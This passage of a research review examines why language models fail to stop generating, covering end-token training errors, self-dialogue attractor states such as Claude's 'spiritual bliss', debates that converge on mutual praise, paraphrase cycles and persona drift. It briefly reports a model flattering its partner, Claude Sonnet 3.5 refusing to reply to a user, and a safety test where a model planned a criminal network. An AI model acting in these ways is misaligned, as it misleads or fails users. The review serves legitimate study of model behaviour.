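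A second test used commands such as "walk around left thrice", which a network had to translate into a list of actions. Networks trained on lists of up to 22 actions usually stopped too early when the correct list was longer. Newman and colleagues then blocked the end token and cut each output at the correct length. The networks trained with the end token got 18% of the lists right, compared with 61% for those trained without it. Once the end token had become the most probable choice, the activations hardly changed, and the networks prevented from choosing it tended to repeat their last action or add unrelated ones. A model can therefore start repeating itself because it is forced to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

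This is only indirect evidence about runaway generation, because the networks erred by stopping too early. The effect also depends on the task. Training without the end token gave no consistent advantage in German-to-English translation, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length.

Blocking the end token causes similar damage in models that describe images. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) did this in *The Devil is in the EOS* to get longer captions from BLIP-2, a model fine-tuned on short ones. In one version of the model, captions grew from about 10 words to 30, but their coherence, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.13 to 1.33. When the researchers instead gradually trained the model to give the end token less probability, captions grew to 34 words and coherence rose slightly to 3.27, so length alone did not cause the drop. The blocked model had to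 continue from a point where it had learned only to stop, while the trained model had adjusted what it wrote before that point. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva also cite earlier work in which training on long captions weakened the end token, and models kept writing after they had described everything relevant.

More recent work suggests that larger models do more than count tokens. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that activations early in the network closely track how many tokens the model has written, and that scaling some of them changes the length of the output. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear probe on the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to estimate how many tokens were still to come. The estimate normally fell by 0.7 per token, but it jumped by more than 70 tokens on average when the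 model changed course by writing "Wait", so it must reflect more than the current position. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations in the direction that the probe had found made its answers to maths problems longer, so the model seems to use this information.

These figures also suggest that second-guessing could postpone the end of an answer. If the two averages held throughout, one "Wait" every 100 tokens would cancel the decline in between, and the expected end would never come closer. Merzouk and colleagues did not test this on looping outputs, but it would fit the semantic loops of reasoning models, in which words such as "Wait" become more frequent before the text starts to repeat verbatim.

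An open-ended instruction makes it harder for the model to decide when to stop, because it has to rely on cues such as the usual length of similar texts or a sentence that sounds like an ending. None of these studies used open-ended instructions, so it is unknown how well these cues work with them.

### When training leaves out the end token

Ending an output is one of the rarest events a model has to learn. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a radiology report contains many stock phrases but only one end token. The standard loss gives that token no more weight than any other. A report that runs on may describe findings that the image doesn't show.

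The loss changes the end token's score, or logit, in two ways. If p is its current probability, the push on the score at each position is proportional to

- 1 − p where the text ends
- −p where the text continues

Training raises the end token's score at true end points and lowers it everywhere else. If developers mask the end token (leave it out of the loss), training only lowers its score. End tokens still appear in the model's input, but the model no longer learns to produce them.

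Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), researchers at Baidu, describe finding such a mistake in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*. After they trained an existing model on another 200 billion tokens, its scores improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14. The model seemed at first to have become worse at reasoning.

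On 5,545 of the BBH questions, mostly multiple-choice, the model gave the right answer more often than before but kept writing after it. The benchmark requires an exact match, so a correct answer followed by any extra text was marked wrong. In about 60% of these cases, the extra text began with the marker that introduces a new web page in the training data. One output correctly answered "Yes" and then continued with a page from a forum for financial analysts.

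End tokens made up 0.1% of the training data and were all in the right places, but the training code had masked them. Li, Yuan and Xu repeated the training with the same data and settings and restored only this part of the loss:

| | Before the extra training | End token masked | End token restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Answers that begin correctly | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
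| Share of these with extra text | 0.18% | 62.66% | 0.31% |

This is strong causal evidence because only one setting differed between the last two columns. The correct answer came first equally often in both, so the repair affected only whether the model stopped. The original model could stop, so continued training without this signal can undo an ability a model already has. Most published examples of extra text are not repetitive, but one output repeated "March 5, 1973 minus 7 days" over and over, so the same fault may also make a model more prone to loops.

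Developers can make the same mistake when they fine-tune a model. Training software processes several texts at once, fills up the shorter ones with a padding token, and leaves that token out of the loss. If the end token also serves as padding, the software leaves out the real end tokens too, and the model never learns when to stop, as *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) warns. Counting the padding in the loss can instead make a model stop too early. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) describes this problem in diffusion language models, which fill in a text of fixed length and learn to use end tokens for the unused space. Given room for 1,024 tokens, one such model wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with end tokens.

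Even a model that has learned to stop depends on the surrounding software to recognise its stop signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a chat template turns a conversation into a single string of tokens, with markers that show where each message begins and ends. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) compares five chat templates and shows that these markers differ between models. If the software is set to stop at one marker and the model writes another, the output could continue past its proper end, perhaps with an invented reply from the user. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that even a missing line break or an extra space in the template can make a model perform significantly worse, but it does not measure whether such differences stop a model from ending its output.

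## What happens when two copies of a model talk with no task?

The clearest cases of conversations that cannot end on their own come from self-dialogue, where two instances of the same model talk without a human. The software passes each message to the other instance as if a user had written it, and stops after a fixed number of turns. With no task to finish, these conversations often settle into the same style, topic or pattern from many different openings. Researchers call this an attractor state.

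### The "spiritual bliss" of Claude Opus 4

The best-known attractor state appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two instances and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom", which are open-ended but not self-referential. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the instances still soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Sanskrit words, emoji and nearly empty messages were common by then. In one example, an instance sent a folded-hands emoji and the word "[Silence]", and the other replied "[Perfect stillness]".

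Anthropic also counted words and symbols in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. Almost all of them shared a theme, with "consciousness" occurring in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, and only one contained a verbatim loop of it on a large scale, with 2,725 uses. That conversation supplied about nine in ten of all the spiral emojis, since the average of 15 per conversation implies a total of about 3,000.

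Some conversations that began with a task also reached the spiritual state. In automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions did so within 50 turns. One began with the model planning a criminal network with darknet servers and laundered cryptocurrency, and ended with single Chinese characters and lines about a gateless gate.

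### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a larger comparison, in which each model held 200 conversations of 30 turns with another instance of itself. Each conversation started from some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table shows the main figures, with a dash where the card's text gives none.

| Model | Most common topic | Reported end state |
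|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | consciousness | "spiritual bliss" (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | exchanges of single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty, mostly about its own experience (50%) | circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%) |

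Models from the 4.5 generation onward no longer reached the spiritual state. Emoji use varied even more, averaging 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1, 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. The new end states are calmer but still repetitive. In some conversations, the instances began by inventing a small task or question, but this structure faded within a few turns. The instances then either signalled that the conversation should end or drifted into repetition.

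One conversation between two instances of Mythos Preview shows both stages. They discussed whether their uncertainty was sincere, wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One sent a handshake emoji and promised "No more echoes from me". The other thanked it for taking on the job of staying silent and called this the last word. The first then replied with a turtle emoji, which referred to their sonnet, and more goodbyes followed.

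Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) has sections on the model's preferences and its view of its circumstances, but none on conversations between two copies of the model.

### Models from other companies

Other models settle into different states. In informal tests from February 2026, each model held five conversations of 30 turns, with openings such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and then revise them version by version. Grok 4.1 Fast's conversations ended in strings of invented cosmic words. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 discussed self-awareness, said goodbye and exchanged blank messages until one wrote that the silence had also become a loop.

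Each model ended in roughly the same way from all five openings, but five conversations are a small sample. The openings were also similar, and all of them offered freedom in a rather dreamy tone, which may have encouraged spiritual talk. A drier instruction might have produced different endings. In the Opus 4.5 conversations, both instances seemed to know from the start that they were talking to another AI, although their stated system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", so they may have received a different one.

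*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models from six companies in longer conversations of 60 messages. The prompt told each instance that it was an AI agent talking to another, and that it could explore any direction "that calls to you". Every main conversation opened with "Hello!". Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it.

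The percentages from Anthropic and from Lopez-Sola and colleagues shouldn't be compared directly, although the result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the state had disappeared by that generation. The two groups defined the state differently. Anthropic counted long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity signs and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues sorted each stretch of conversation into one of six phases and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". Symbolic compression could include the exchanges of single emoji that Anthropic put in a separate category. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also used a more suggestive prompt and had Sonnet 4.5 itself assign the phases.

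Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested whether these conversations affect what a model does next. They placed a finished conversation in a model's context and then sent the model 300 harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose in all five models that had room to improve, although only marginally in GPT-4.1 nano. It rose more after conversations that had reached the spiritual state. But those conversations came mainly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, so the models themselves may account for the difference. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful answers less common, which suggests the spiritual content is not essential.

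### From a topic to a loop

A conversation can reach a verbatim loop through a series of reasonable steps. In one of the February tests, two instances of GPT-5.2 were given the topic of climbing. They began by asking each other about their level and preferred style, and each offered to tailor its advice to the answers. Neither climbs, so the questions had no useful answers. They moved on to why difficulty grades differ between gyms, and then to what a climber might say when an argument about grades breaks out. They then kept editing that line to make it shorter and friendlier. When nothing was left to improve, they sent the sentences "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale." back and forth without changing them.

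The self-reinforcement found in single outputs could help sustain such a loop. Each instance's context includes the whole conversation, so every repeated message becomes another example for both. But nobody has measured this effect in self-dialogue.

Farewells can become a semantic loop, in which the same meaning repeats in different words. Two instances of Olmo 3.1 Instruct, an open model, wished each other peace with images of harbours, tides and guiding stars. Each instance rearranged the images in its reply and ended with another wish, which the other returned.

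Debates can also end in agreement and repeated praise, even when the two sides start from opposite positions. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics, such as free college tuition, for 20 turns. One side received reasons to support a proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. On a scale from −1 (rejection) to 1 (endorsement), agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini ended up praising each other's commitment and thoughtfulness in nearly the same words at every turn and barely mentioning uniforms.

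Ko and Geiping also measured how much wording consecutive messages shared, using ROUGE-L. This score is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common in the same order, and a score of 1 means identical. It levelled off between about 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, which is close to verbatim repetition. For Claude and Grok it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. All of these conversations had drifted towards a recognisable style, but most of the wording in the Claude and Grok debates was still new. An attractor state therefore need not be a verbatim loop, or even a semantic one, since a conversation can keep one style while its content moves on.

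### Does each model have its own end state?

To compare end states across topics, Ko and Geiping turned each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. They subtracted each topic's average embedding so that a debate about tuition and one about uniforms could end in the same place. The endpoint of a debate is the position of its last message.

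For each model A, they then asked whether its endpoints lie apart from those of the most similar other model. Let W(A) be the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre, and d²(A, B) the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and one of B. The basin separation score is

S(A) = (smallest d²(A, B) over all other models B) / W(A)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping concluded that every model has a region of its own, because all eight scores exceed one. But the score exceeds one almost by definition. The average squared distance between two groups of points can be split into two parts:

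d²(A, B) = W(A) + D(A, B)

Here D(A, B) is the average squared distance of B's endpoints from the centre of A's. Dividing d²(A, B) by W(A) gives S(A) = 1 + D(A, B)/W(A), which is never less than one. For example, if two models both have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line, W(A) is 1 and d²(A, B) is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, so the score is 2 even though their endpoints coincide.

A threshold of 2 is therefore more informative, and four of the eight models fall below it: Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok's endpoints had an average squared distance of 0.31 from their own centre, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's endpoints were closer to Grok's centre, at 0.17. Gemini's endpoints form a compact group that could be recognisable even inside Grok's wide one, but the score does not show that the two regions are separate.

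Other results in the same study support a weaker version of the claim. The debates started in a shared region and moved apart by model. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of them with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar places. The models also separated when neither side had a position to defend. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a silhouette score of 0.07, while grouping them by topic gave −0.03. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly points fall into groups, so the model predicts the endpoint better than the topic does, but the groups overlap heavily.

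These regions are also much broader than the word "attractor" suggests. If debates on different topics were converging, their messages should lie closer together at the end than at the start. The spread of the messages shrank in only three of the eight models. It grew in the other five, most in Claude Opus 4.5, where it was 2.6 times as large by the last turn. However, the debates lasted only ten turns.

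### Changing the partner, the role or the rules

If an end state depends on two copies reinforcing each other's habits, a different partner should change it. Ko and Geiping measured how far a model moves towards its partner's usual endpoint. Let s_A and s_B be the endpoints that models A and B reach with their own copies, and let m be A's endpoint in a debate with B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

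A value of 0 means that A did not move towards B's endpoint, and 1 means that it moved the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27. It pulled four of its five partners clearly more than they pulled it, and it and Qwen 3.5 pulled each other about equally. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest value, 0.67, but that figure comes from a single pairing, with GPT-4o mini. On average, the endpoints of two different models were 24% closer together after they debated each other than after each debated its own copy.

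Models also picked up specific habits from their partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. In a debate about banning mobile phones, it asked whether the two sides had really tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. This question could have broken the loop, but Gemini Flash Lite praised it and adopted the same reflective style, and such commentary became part of the loop.

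Something similar happened in the February tests when Claude Sonnet 4.5 talked to Grok. They invented a colour called "synchroil", then wrote a covenant and performed a ritual in its honour. Sonnet pointed out that they were repeating their own material and proposed ending the conversation, but the loop continued. Grok agreed in the same ceremonial language, and both finished by exchanging identical lines of squares and waves.

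The conversations were more ordinary at first when one copy played a human user. Grok, in the role of a bored office worker, asked another instance of itself for help with a spreadsheet. Within several turns they were also discussing fantasy football, video games and beer recipes, and the messages grew into an excited list of all these subjects at once. When Claude played the user, it repeatedly tried to end the conversation, at one point by describing a laptop being closed. The other instance always had another turn, so the two kept saying goodbye, with hearts and hugs.

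Forbidding the usual end state worked only for a while. In one conversation, GPT-5.2's system prompt contained instructions not to design frameworks, use version numbers or write structured documents, and to talk like a person. The conversation began with why busy days can feel unsatisfying. By turn 22, one instance was giving the other fixed lists of options to choose from so that the first could return a ten-minute exercise. Three conversations with the same rules and climbing as the topic stayed on climbing but became highly technical, with long analyses of how one slipping foot leads to the next. The concrete topic seems to have helped more than the prohibition alone, but three runs with one model are little evidence.

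### Why neither side can end the conversation

In most of the experiments, the models had no way to end the conversation, because an end token ends only the current message. If one instance writes "Goodbye", the other has to reply, and assistants are trained on examples in which friendly messages get friendly replies. An empty message only passes the turn back. Even if both instances tried to end the conversation, the transcript would run to its limit and fill up with attempts to conclude. Some of the end states could therefore be due to the set-up as much as to the model.

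Mythos Preview's conversations with people support this reading. Anthropic found that the model tends to wind down a conversation or look for a final word earlier than the user expects, even on pleasant topics. A person can accept the ending or change the subject, so the habit appears as premature closing. When the model talks with another copy of itself, both try to close, and they end up talking about being unable to conclude.

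The model could describe the problem without solving it. When a user pointed out its habit, it broke off a reply mid-sentence, and later confirmed that it had done so on purpose. It then noted that explaining the joke was another way of closing. Its account doesn't establish what caused the behaviour, but it shows why talk about endings can sustain itself, since every comment on the failure to end adds something new to answer.

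A human who contributes almost nothing can produce a similar decline. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with a user who repeatedly wrote only "hi". For about seven turns the model remarked on the pattern. It then began a story, a newsletter or a collection of facts and expanded it over 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. In one story, eleven animals set out to confront a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a plain "hi". In a one-off test, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, instead warned the user that it would stop responding. It had no way to end the conversation, so it answered each further message with "[No response]".

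In a variant of the Claude Opus 4 self-dialogues, Anthropic let the instances end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically finished before the spiritual language, emoji and silence set in. If the chance of ending were the same at every turn, an average of seven turns would imply a chance of about one in seven. Only about 1% of conversations would then reach turn 30, so the late stages that made the original experiment famous would hardly ever occur.

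This is the most direct evidence that the lack of an exit matters, but it is limited. Anthropic doesn't report how many conversations there were or how the option was worded. Telling a model that it may leave could itself prompt it to think about leaving, even if the conversation isn't finished. A better test would compare instructions that mention the exit once with instructions that mention it repeatedly, and would also include a neutral tool that doesn't end the conversation. The comparisons of later Claude models, the debates and the 60-message conversations all ran to a fixed length, so it is unknown whether an exit would work as well for the other end states.

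## Is self-reference the trigger, and are these end states products of training?

An instruction such as "Keep describing what is going on inside you" has three features that could each lead to a loop. The model is the topic, its own earlier text is its only new input, and the task has no defined end. Nobody has varied these features separately while counting loops. Related experiments suggest that a model can loop on any topic, that feeding its output back to it can be enough to cause a loop, and that post-training shapes what the loops look like.

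### Telling a model to attend to itself

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) tested how models respond when a prompt directs them to their own processing. The prompt told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on "any focus itself" and to "Continuously feed output back into input". Language models already feed their output back into their input, so the second instruction changes nothing in the software. After each model replied, Berg and colleagues asked it what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Another model then judged whether the answer reported one.

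They asked the same question in three control conditions. One began with an instruction to write a history of the Roman Empire, continuously building on the previous outputs. Another began with a request for ideas about consciousness as a concept, and in the last the question came without any preparation. The table shows how often each model reported an experience in 50 trials:

| Model | Question only | Ideas about consciousness | Roman history | Attend to own focus |
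|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 82% | 100% |

The prompt had a large effect on six of the models. Claude Opus 4 reported an experience in every trial even without preparation, so the prompt could not raise its rate. Because Claude Opus 4 is also the model known for "spiritual bliss" in self-dialogue, the effect on the other six does little to explain that behaviour.

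In their second experiment, Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed features linked to deception and role-play, and in 16% when they amplified those features. They argue that if the model were only playing a role, amplification should have produced more such claims. The model also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with the features suppressed (0.44) than with them amplified (0.20).

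In the third experiment, Berg and colleagues asked each model to describe its current state in five adjectives and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt, 0.628 after the Roman history, 0.603 with no preparation and 0.587 after the ideas about consciousness. In the fourth experiment, models worked on paradoxes, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that it is false, and then reflected on any sense of inner conflict. A judging model gave the highest self-awareness scores after the self-referential prompt.

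None of the four experiments measured whether a model failed to stop. One published answer, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, resembles a semantic loop: "The direct is the subjective. The subjective is the experience." But a single example chosen for publication can't show how often models loop. The Roman history prompt would have been a good control for loops, because it also asks the model to keep building on its output and sets no end. Comparing reply lengths for the two prompts would have been a simple first test of whether the topic matters.

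### Doubts about the experience reports

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two general reasons to discount what models say about their inner life. Their training text is full of human descriptions of experience, and the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate such descriptions without internally representing the imitation as role-play, in which case suppressing role-play features would not remove the claims.

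The self-referential prompt may also just avoid the situations that trigger a model's trained denial of consciousness. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the chat template alone can change how a model talks about itself. Berg and colleagues reply that steering had no effect after the control prompts and little effect on other content that training discourages, such as violence. But when other researchers steered Llama 3.1 with such features, using open-source autoencoders, the results depended heavily on the layer, strength and context.

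The similarity result is also weaker than its significance test suggests. The 9,591 pairs of self-referential answers come from only 139 answers, each appearing in 138 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A prompt about focus and the present could lead different models to choose similar adjectives even if they had no internal state in common.

Self-reports depend on wording in other experiments too. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), tool descriptions that mentioned relief from strain changed what models reported about themselves, although this language was irrelevant to the task. Telling Gemini and Grok to ignore this language did not remove the effect. In *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026), Bricknell showed 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek V3 and asked after each one which part felt "most alive". The answers fell into five groups, which a simple classifier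 could partly predict from the preceding conversation. One commenter pointed out that the question might have created the groups.

*Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026), a follow-up to Berg and colleagues' work, measured how much Gemini's answers varied when it was asked each of twelve questions 30 times. Instability, defined as one minus the average similarity of the answers, was 0.343 for questions about the model's experience, 0.192 for open philosophical questions and 0.105 for questions with a checkable answer. These results fit poorly with the idea that self-reference draws a model into one fixed state. But only the questions about experience came after Berg and colleagues' prompt, so the prompt and the topic may each have contributed to the difference.

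There is better evidence that the topic affects a model's internal state. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) describes a direction in activation space linked to introspection. Before the model had written anything, prompts inviting introspection activated this direction about 2.5 times as strongly as prompts discouraging it. Steering along it produced almost no introspective vocabulary when the task was to write code or a recipe. It is unknown whether this internal state makes stopping harder, but self-reference is not necessary for a loop, as the exchange about climbing grades and the debate about school uniforms show.

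### Feeding a model its own text

A model's own output can lead it into a cycle even when each step is an ordinary writing task. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The results alternated between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", then again that it "serves as a safeguard".

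To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version Tᵢ with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here d is the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle has a τ of 1. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini's τ of 0.83 means that its versions two rounds apart had an average distance of 0.17.

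The model saw only the latest version, so it could not copy the earlier one from its context as it does in a verbatim loop. The cycle must come from the model's preferences among wordings. If "protection" and "safeguard" are each the most likely replacement for the other, paraphrasing twice restores the original. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, with a τ of 0.87 for translating a text back and forth. When they also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

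The cycles persisted through most attempts to break them. Wang and colleagues alternated between four models, varied the prompts and raised the temperature, but a two-step pattern remained until the text became nonsense. Swapping 5% of the words in each text lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.62, while replacing the same share with synonyms lowered it only to 0.73. Part of the stability came from the method. In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, which favours the same wordings every time. Choosing one at random weakened the cycle.

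### Moving a settled loop

A conversation that has settled into an attractor in the strict sense should return there after a small disturbance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted other text along the way. Under the append rule, the software added each output to a growing transcript; under the replace rule, it kept only the latest output; and under a third rule, it arranged the history as a dialogue. Kaplanski then clustered the texts by similarity and checked where each run ended.

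Chance alone accounted for much of the variation. Under the append rule, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting about 40 tokens into one of the two runs raised that rate to roughly 50%, and inserting 400 raised it to 67%, so the disturbance added at most 32 percentage points.

Whether a run stayed out of its original cluster depended on how much history the software kept. When it kept the last 12,000 characters, 36% of runs left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and stayed out until the end. With the full history, about 50% did so after 400 tokens and 75% to 80% after 1,500. The full history still contained the inserted text at the last step, while the shorter one usually didn't. Varied insertions also had a more lasting effect than one passage repeated to the same length.

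Loops seemed very easy to move under the replace rule, but mainly because the inserted text became the entire next input. When the model saw the text for one step and the software did not store it, only 12% to 32% of runs changed clusters. In most self-dialogues, both instances see the entire conversation, so a long interruption by a person might have a lasting effect. Kaplanski did not count loops, though, and a run that changed clusters could simply have entered another loop.

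### When nothing marks the end

Few experiments isolate the lack of a finishing condition. Every paraphrase in Wang and colleagues' study was a complete task with a clear end, yet the series still looped. Clear endings for individual steps are therefore not enough to prevent loops if the whole process has none. The best evidence that an exit helps is Anthropic's variant of the Claude Opus 4 self-dialogues, in which the instances could leave and did so after about seven turns. But that variant only let them stop and gave them no criterion for when their work was complete.

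### Olmo at different stages of training

The informal self-dialogue tests from February 2026 also covered Olmo, whose developers publish checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training). The tests used the same five conversation openings for each checkpoint. Olmo's post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

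- At step 1000 of supervised fine-tuning, the instances repeated lists of what an assistant should do. They added postscripts, then postscripts to the postscripts, each with another offer of help.
- At step 6000, all five conversations became verbatim two-turn cycles. In one, the instances kept sending each other the same paragraph of thanks and offers of support.
- After preference training, the conversations were more varied. They included a programming tutorial and a fantasy story whose plot kept moving.
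- Early in reinforcement learning, at steps 50 and 500, the subjects included physics, gene editing and glowing squid.
- By step 2300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to calm, minimal lines such as "Just being. Together."

These results are good evidence that post-training affects the form of a loop. The change after preference training suggests that a later stage can remove verbatim cycles that an earlier one left behind. Those cycles may arise because fine-tuning teaches a model to answer friendly messages with offers of help, which neither instance needs. The calm lines are harder to explain, because the reinforcement learning is unlikely to have rewarded that style directly if it mainly rewarded answers that software can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

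But with only five conversations per checkpoint, the results could vary a lot by chance. If half of all conversations at some checkpoint became meditative, at least four out of five would do so about 19% of the time. Even if all five conversations looped, the true rate could be 55%. The checkpoints also came from two versions of Olmo, Instruct and Think, so they do not form one continuous training history. The released models had no single end state, although some of their conversations ended in farewell loops.

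### Four explanations for the end states

The explanation that fits these findings best is that small trained habits grow as each message responds to the last. Scott Alexander proposed it in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), by analogy with image generation. If ChatGPT repeatedly copies a picture, slight changes in the same direction add up until the people in it become grotesque caricatures. Alexander suggests that training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded produced a character that is "kind of a hippie", with a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and bliss.

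Such a tendency could go unnoticed in ordinary use because it starts small and compounds. Suppose spiritual language makes up 1% of the first message and its share grows by 15% with every message. It reaches 4% after ten messages and 66% after thirty. These numbers are invented, but if the explanation is right, end states should exaggerate a model's normal habits and differ between models, as they often do.

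However, amplification does not affect everything a model expresses. Ko and Geiping also had models discuss policy topics without assigned sides, asking for their positions after each turn. The models settled at different levels of support and did not become steadily more extreme. Agreement and praise did increase in their debates, so conversation may amplify how models address each other more than the opinions they express. Amplification alone also does not explain paraphrase cycles, in which the text alternates between two versions instead of moving further in one direction.

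Another explanation is that self-dialogue is so unlike the conversations in post-training that the model behaves like a base model again, one without post-training. The loops should then resemble those of base models, which often repeat themselves verbatim. A finding by Lopez-Sola and colleagues offers some indirect support. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B answered a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and alive much as people do, while the post-trained version gave bleaker answers. Self-dialogue moved the answers of six other models closer to the human average.

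The content of the loops counts against a full return to base-model behavior. There is no particular reason to expect a base model to offer help endlessly, as Olmo did after fine-tuning, or to revise frameworks version by version, as GPT-5.2 did. Olmo's meditative style was also most common late in reinforcement learning, when the model had been through most of its post-training. The February tests did not report results for the base model, so they lack the comparison that would test this explanation directly.

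In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation, that models drift away from the assistant persona. They had three open models play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. The assistant axis runs from the average across these characters to the activations during the model's normal behaviour. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their awareness. When the researchers pushed the activations far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

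This would explain the spiritual style well, and also why a concrete task can delay it. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Earlier drift therefore seems to have little effect on where a model moves next, and practical questions can reverse it. In self-dialogue, the latest message comes from another copy that may have drifted too, so neither instance supplies such a question.

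If drift causes the end states, keeping a model near the assistant end should prevent them. Lu and colleagues developed a method for this called activation capping. With h for the model's activations, v for the assistant axis (scaled to length one) and τ for the lowest permitted position on it, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the limit is 5, the rule moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model above 5 unchanged. Capping reduced harmful answers to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on standard benchmarks. Lu and colleagues did not test capping on self-dialogue or count loops. Capping would probably not prevent every loop, since an endless exchange of offers to help is already typical of an assistant.

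Finally, a model might reach an end state because it prefers to be there. A model with that preference should stay when it has the option to leave, but the instances of Claude Opus 4 usually left before the late stages began. They discussed consciousness before leaving, so they may favour the topic without favouring the repetitive ending. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proposal to end its ritual with Grok also counts against a preference for continuing. Asking the models would not settle the question, because their self-reports change easily with wording. A better test would offer the model several topics and an exit, and measure whether it gives up something else to return to the same state.

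### An experiment with eight conditions

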